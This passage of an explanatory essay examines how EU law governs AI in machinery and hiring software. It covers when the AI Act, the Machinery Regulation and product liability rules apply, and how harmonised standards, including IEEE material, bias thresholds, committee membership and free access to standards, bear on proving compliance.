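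It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving. The term suggests a machine that changes after sale, but many safety systems learn during development and then stay fixed. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial commentary without legal authority, favours a reading based on a system's capabilities rather than on when it learns. The purpose of the outside assessment also suggests that fixed systems could count. It is required partly because the risks of new technology are hard to assess, and a neural network that no longer learns can still fail in ways that are hard to predict.

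This ambiguity would have remained if machinery had stayed in Section A, because under the AI Act a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If the forklift's brake does not count as self-evolving, and no other rule requires such an assessment, the Act's high-risk rules would not have covered it either.

The high-risk rules for products would have started on 2 August 2028 even without the move out of Section A, because the Omnibus postponed them for toys and lifts too. The move by itself therefore does not leave workers without AI-specific protection until then. The unions have a better argument about what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically on 2 August 2028. Now they will apply on that date only if the Commission writes the rules in time and neither the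 Parliament nor the Council objects. The unions therefore have good reason to demand an early draft and a clear timetable.

### A factory robot

Suppose a company makes a robot arm that welds car doors. A camera with AI software slows the arm when somebody comes within two metres. The company sells the camera and the software as part of the robot.

The software is clearly a safety component under the AI Act, because its purpose is to protect people. The Omnibus narrowed the definition slightly to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, such as a program that plans shorter movements to save electricity. But if an error in that program could swing the arm into a worker, the program still counts as a safety component.

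| From | What binds the maker |
|---|---|
| Already in force | The Machinery Directive of 2006, which requires a risk assessment, protection against moving parts and normally an emergency stop, but has no rules specific to AI |
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules, for robots placed on the market after that date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment and decision logs if the software counts as self-evolving |
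| 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Commission's additional requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The AI Act requires almost nothing of this company directly, but ordinary machinery law still covers the robot. If an AI error makes the arm strike a worker, the authorities can already act under that law, since a robot that fails to protect people is unsafe whatever the cause. They cannot yet use it to demand evidence about the training data.

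The company's most urgent decision is whether to book an outside assessment. If the software continues to learn in the factory, the company needs one for robots it places on the market from 20 January. If the software stays fixed after development, the company could conclude that it doesn't need one. That would save money, but an authority that disagreed could order the robots off the market. Getting the assessment is safer legally, and also physically, because the component controls whether a steel arm stops in time.

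### A hiring system

Another company sells software that ranks job applications and answers applicants' questions through a chatbot. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. AI that performs only a minor task is an exception, unless it profiles people, for example by using their personal data to evaluate their suitability for a job.

Some rules already apply to the company. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The company therefore cannot legally sell employers a tool that scores how enthusiastic applicants look in a video interview. Since August 2026, it has also had to design the chatbot so that applicants know it is not a person.

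Data protection and equality law apply too, though much of the responsibility falls on the employer. People generally have a right not to face significant decisions that a computer makes alone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An employer who automatically rejects everyone below the top 20 candidates therefore takes a legal risk even before the high-risk rules apply.

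Those rules will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. The company will then have to manage risks, check its training data for bias, document the system, keep logs and register the product. It will also have to design the software so that recruiters understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much and can disregard its ranking. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation.

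The company assesses its own software before the sale, and no outside body has to check it. Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, a national authority would have examined the software and issued a certificate. Self-assessment is cheaper, but it lets the company judge first whether its software is biased, even though it profits from a favourable answer.

The Omnibus already allows the company to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct discriminatory bias and other data would not be enough. The company must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias.

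The Omnibus also keeps a generous exception for older products. If the company launches its software in October 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling the same model after 2 December without meeting the new requirements, because the exception depends on when the first unit went on the market. Adding a tool for assessing video interviews in March 2028 would probably be a significant change in the design, and the whole system would then have to comply. Software for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change.

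Most AI companies update their products too often to use this exception for long. But it benefits companies that leave an old system unchanged, even if that system ranks job applicants unfairly. A private employer buying such software in 2028 should therefore ask whether it meets the high-risk requirements rather than assume it does because of the purchase date.

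## Can following a technical standard prove compliance with the law?

Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but it is not conclusive proof. An IEEE standard has no such effect by itself, though a company may use one as part of its evidence. By late October 2026 the AI Act had only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so most of the Act's technical requirements had none. It is also disputed whether any technical standard can show that an AI system respects fundamental rights.

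### From request to presumption

EU product laws set goals and usually leave the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to log events but doesn't specify a file format. A harmonised standard that supplies such details goes through four steps.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies to write standards on particular subjects. CENELEC deals with electrical engineering, ETSI with telecommunications and CEN with most other fields. For high-risk AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. It listed ten subjects, according to Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*.
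2. **Drafting.** CEN and CENELEC do this work in a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts, who may work for companies, research institutes or public authorities. The experts negotiate a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
3. **Citation.** The Commission checks the finished standard against its request. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's number and title, but not the text, in the EU's Official Journal.
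4. **Presumption of conformity.** From then on, a company that follows the standard has the benefit of the presumption.

Suppose a future harmonised standard requires recruitment software to record the time, the software version and the input data for every ranking. If an authority questions the logs of a company that followed the standard, the company can cite the standard in its defence. The authority can still prove that the logs don't meet the legal requirements, perhaps because they omit changes that recruiters made by hand. A competitor that designed its own logs has to explain why they comply with the law.

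Gornet and Maxwell note that applying harmonised standards also lets providers of certain high-risk systems check their own compliance instead of undergoing an outside assessment.

These advantages make harmonised standards less voluntary than they look. In *Fra.bo* (2012), an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings had lost its certificate from a private German association. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, so few buyers wanted uncertified ones. The EU's Court of Justice held that the association had to respect the rules on free trade between member states because it controlled access to the market in practice. In *James Elliott* (2016), a dispute over stone that had swollen and damaged a building in Dublin, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

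### How IEEE content could enter

The IEEE isn't one of the three recognised European standards bodies, so the Commission can't ask it for a harmonised standard or cite IEEE 7001 as one in the Official Journal. A company may still build its logs to IEEE 7001, or to any other technical specification, and use that as evidence, but it would have to show for itself that the logs meet the AI Act's requirements.

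IEEE standards could gain more legal force through ISO and IEC, among other ways. Both have agreements with CEN and CENELEC to avoid duplicating work. According to Gornet and Maxwell, about 33 per cent of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73 per cent of CENELEC's come from IEC. IEEE 7000 is already an ISO/IEC standard, so CEN and CENELEC could adopt it more easily than other IEEE standards, but the Commission would still have to cite it.

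JTC 21 could also write IEEE material into its own standards. If companies used an IEEE method so widely that it became the state of the art, the drafters of harmonised standards would find it hard to ignore.

If the European standards bodies deliver unsatisfactory standards or none at all, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which are legal acts that serve as an alternative to harmonised standards, as KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* explains. Under the AI Act these also give a presumption of conformity, and the Commission could draw on IEEE texts when writing them. But Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns in *Common Specifications* that it is unclear who would take part in the drafting and whether the process would be as open as ordinary standardisation. It also expects complications over copyright.

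In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that might help the IEEE. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it would allow greater use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. Other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised technical work. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, also lists "designated SDOs" (standards development organisations) among the proposal's main elements. The IEEE might try to become one, but the Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants the number of recognised European standards bodies to stay at three because it fears that more would dilute industry's contribution.

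### Eight IEEE documents against the draft AI Act

During negotiations on the AI Act, the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, examined how useful IEEE documents could be for the law. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight of them: IEEE 7000, drafts of IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7003, the well-being standard IEEE 7010, a draft on evaluating deep learning, and three sets of certification criteria on accountability, transparency and bias.

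Two experts independently reviewed each document with the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They considered, among other things, how detailed the document was, how easily someone could check compliance with it, and what it left out. They also scored how well it covered each relevant article of the draft Act. Each score was roughly breadth multiplied by depth, with 1 meaning full coverage in the best possible detail, so a document that covered three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score about 0.56. Other experts then compared the most relevant IEEE documents with those of ISO and IEC.

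| Requirement in the draft AI Act | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 (draft) | IEEE 7003 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data quality and governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

The scores are expert judgements, not measurements, so a gap of a few hundredths means little. They also can't be added together, since two documents may cover the same part of an article.

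The draft of IEEE 7001, the transparency standard, scored lowest of the three on transparency. The Act's article on transparency is mostly about the instructions that come with a system, which cover matters such as its purpose and limitations, while IEEE 7001 is mostly about explaining how the system behaves. The draft did much better on record-keeping because it requires logs. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought the simpler levels of IEEE 7001 suited the Act best. Some of the highest levels depended on experimental methods, whereas the Commission had asked for established ones. They also found words in the draft such as "detailed" and "appropriate" too vague for consistent assessment, and thought it said too little about how people can intervene in a system's operation.

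The researchers valued IEEE 7000 because it turns ethical concerns into product requirements that an assessor can trace. But it mainly covers the early stages of design, whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. It also lacks detail on risks specific to AI, such as those that come from training data. Because IEEE 7000 lets the company choose the values, the researchers wanted any European version to include the Act's risks and values, and they wanted assessors to give priority to checking them.

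The draft of IEEE 7003 filled the most important gap, because ISO and IEC were well behind in writing a technical specification for bias. It covered the whole life of a system and gave practical advice, for example on data that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. But the draft was unfinished, and developers needed more help choosing metrics and thresholds and telling justified from unjustified bias.

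Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that European standardisers look for ways to use the material on bias and record-keeping, possibly in a general standard on trustworthy AI that JTC 21 was planning. They suggested supplementing IEEE 7000 with JTC 21's planned work on AI risks. They thought the IEEE's certification criteria might eventually help assessors verify compliance with the Act.

It is unclear how much of this advice JTC 21 has followed. The one standard the Commission has cited so far is a poor test, because it deals with quality management, and the study gave IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7003 no score on that topic. Standards on bias and logging will be a better test, but a resemblance to the IEEE's standards won't prove that JTC 21 borrowed from them, since engineers working on the same problem often reach similar solutions.

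### One standard cited, the rest unfinished

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. CEN and CENELEC seem to have finished it in the summer of 2026, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a blog post by the German consultancy Dr. Datenschutz. On 19 October the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard therefore has legal effect, though the high-risk rules it supports don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. European Parliament Research reported on 21 October that all the other requested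 standards were still in development.

EN 18286 covers quality management, so it concerns the provider's organisation more than its product. A quality management system consists of procedures for designing and testing products, handling data, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibilities. If the maker of recruitment software follows the standard, the authorities can presume at most that it has met its duties on quality management, not that the software ranks women fairly or that a recruiter can override it.

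The Commission originally gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years to write the AI standards, although it estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029, about 17 months after the first high-risk rules start to apply. The October 2026 proposal is meant to cut the average to four years, partly through clearer deadlines. It would also let companies use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while the full standards are being prepared. This would help with AI only if the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal soon enough.

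The high-risk rules will apply even if standards are missing. Companies would then have to show compliance in other ways, and the Commission could issue common specifications. Late standards are likely to hurt small companies most. Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" human oversight means, but a start-up with ten employees would struggle to do so.

As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. It recommends a voluntary code of practice as a way for developers to comply, but European Parliament Research points out that following the code doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

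### Can a standard certify respect for rights?

Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights. Manufacturers have long used harmonised standards and the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, to show that toys or machines are safe. The AI Act is the first law to extend this system to fundamental rights. But Gornet and Maxwell argue that whether something violates a right depends heavily on context and that a judge has to decide it. They still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

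Their argument can be tested on a numerical limit for bias. Suppose a standard requires recruitment software to shortlist women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men, and vice versa. American regulators adopted a similar rule of thumb in 1978. For software that shortlists a smaller share of women, the calculation is:

ratio = share of women shortlisted ÷ share of men shortlisted

Two employers use such software. All the figures are invented.

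| | Warehouse staff | Lorry drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Women shortlisted | 42 of 100 (42%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Ratio | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Result under the standard | Pass | Fail |

The warehouse software passes, but it marks applicants down for gaps in their CVs, and 40 of the 100 women have a gap because of maternity leave. It shortlists 6 of these 40 women (15 per cent) and 36 of the other 60 (60 per cent). Under EU equality law, disadvantaging a woman because she took maternity leave is sex discrimination. A court could well rule against the employer even though the software passed.

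The software for lorry drivers fails, although it may be lawful. It shortlists everyone who holds a lorry licence and nobody else, and a smaller share of the women who applied have one than of the men. EU law allows a requirement that puts women at a disadvantage if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A driver can't legally do the job without the licence, so a court would very probably accept the requirement. If the employer used the same software to hire office staff who plan the lorries' routes, the employer would probably lose, even if the shortlisting rates for men and women were the same as for the drivers.

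Whether software meets the standard also depends on the metric. If the standard measured mistakes instead of shortlisting rates, the software for drivers would pass, because it correctly identifies every licence holder of either sex. A standards committee that chooses between these metrics therefore partly decides what equal treatment means.

Small numbers cause a further difficulty, because the decision on one applicant can determine whether the software meets the standard. If an employer shortlists half of the men and only ten women apply, shortlisting four women gives a ratio of 0.8, which passes, but shortlisting three gives 0.6, which fails.

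On this evidence, Gornet and Maxwell are right that a fixed threshold can't determine whether an employer has discriminated. The presumption of conformity can't determine this either, because it covers only the AI Act's own requirements. These require the provider to examine its data for bias that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate measures against it. The woman with the gap in her CV can still sue under equality law, even if the software follows every harmonised standard. The danger is that people will overestimate the CE mark's legal effect. An employer may stop asking questions once it sees the mark, and a rejected applicant may assume she has no case.

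A better standard could also have caught the problem in the warehouse. It could treat the ratio as a reason to investigate rather than a final result, require separate tests for groups at known risk, such as people returning from parental leave, and make the provider justify any large gap in writing. But small samples limit this approach. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups, disability or none, and recent parental leave or none make 160 combinations, so 500 applicants would average about three per combination. The provider would have to choose which groups to test, and could choose badly.

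Relying on judges alone would be worse, because a court usually acts only after someone complains, and applicants seldom know how the software ranked them or anyone else. Testing software before it is sold can reveal a crude bias that could otherwise affect thousands of people.

Whether a machine is safe also depends on who uses it and where, and engineers make a moral choice when they set a limit for an acceptable risk of injury, so the contrast with product safety is less sharp than it seems. Discrimination is still harder to recognise than an injury such as a crushed hand, because the same shortlist can be lawful for one job and discriminatory for another. Standards are therefore better suited to specifying the tests, records and explanations that a provider must produce than to declaring a system free of discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell propose a similar role for standards.

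### Who writes the standards?

If standards involve such choices, it matters who sits on the committees. Experts normally join through a national standards body, which charges their employer a membership fee. Anyone can apply, but paying the fee and sparing an employee for years of meetings is easier for a large company than for a charity for disabled people.

Gornet and Maxwell cite research from 2004 that found industry was the largest stakeholder group in ISO. That finding is old and doesn't describe JTC 21, but ISO's membership matters in Europe because many ISO standards become European ones. They also point out that private organisations control every stage, from writing the standards to assessing products. The Commission and the other EU institutions can only approve and supervise this work.

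Standards committees benefit from including engineers who build AI systems, because they know which tests are feasible. A standard written without them might demand something that nobody can do. But these engineers also have interests of their own. The warehouse software has a ratio of 0.84, so it would pass if a committee set the limit at 0.8, but its maker would have to redesign it if the limit were 0.9. The maker's engineer might sincerely believe that 0.8 is the better figure, and people outside the committee could not easily tell whether commercial interests played a part.

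On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency in the development of AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), her request concerns the organisations that write the standards. She can't force the Commission to comply. At a minimum, the public should be able to learn who took part in drafting a standard, who employed them and what objections they raised.

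The Commission's October proposal would strengthen standards bodies' duty to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would add transparency rules. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which the small-business groups SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation published on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

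Small firms would bring different experience to the committees, but a start-up selling recruitment software may want a lenient limit on bias just as much as a large competitor does. Job applicants and trade unions need their own seats, and probably money to pay for experts' time, because an organisation that can't afford to take part would gain little from a seat.

The proposal could also increase political influence over standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports plans for an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering". This steering could help balance industry's influence, although public officials may put European competitiveness ahead of the interests of people affected by AI systems.

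### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies have traditionally sold their standards, including those with legal effect.

The nonprofits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know challenged this practice after the Commission refused to give them copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people need to be able to learn what the law requires. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

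The price of standards matters most to people outside the industry. If an AI provider needed ten standards at €150 each, it would pay €1,500, a small part of the cost of developing a high-risk system. A rejected job applicant who wanted to check whether the hiring software met the standard on bias might not pay €150 before knowing whether she had a case. A journalist or a union would face the same obstacle for every product they wanted to examine.

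Under the October proposal, anyone could read standards developed under EU law free of charge in dedicated online repositories. The main argument against free access is that sales help pay for standards bodies. If they lose this income, they may raise membership fees, which would make it harder for charities and small firms to join the committees. Public funding could prevent that, and it is easier to justify for standards that have legal effect than for those that companies use only among themselves.
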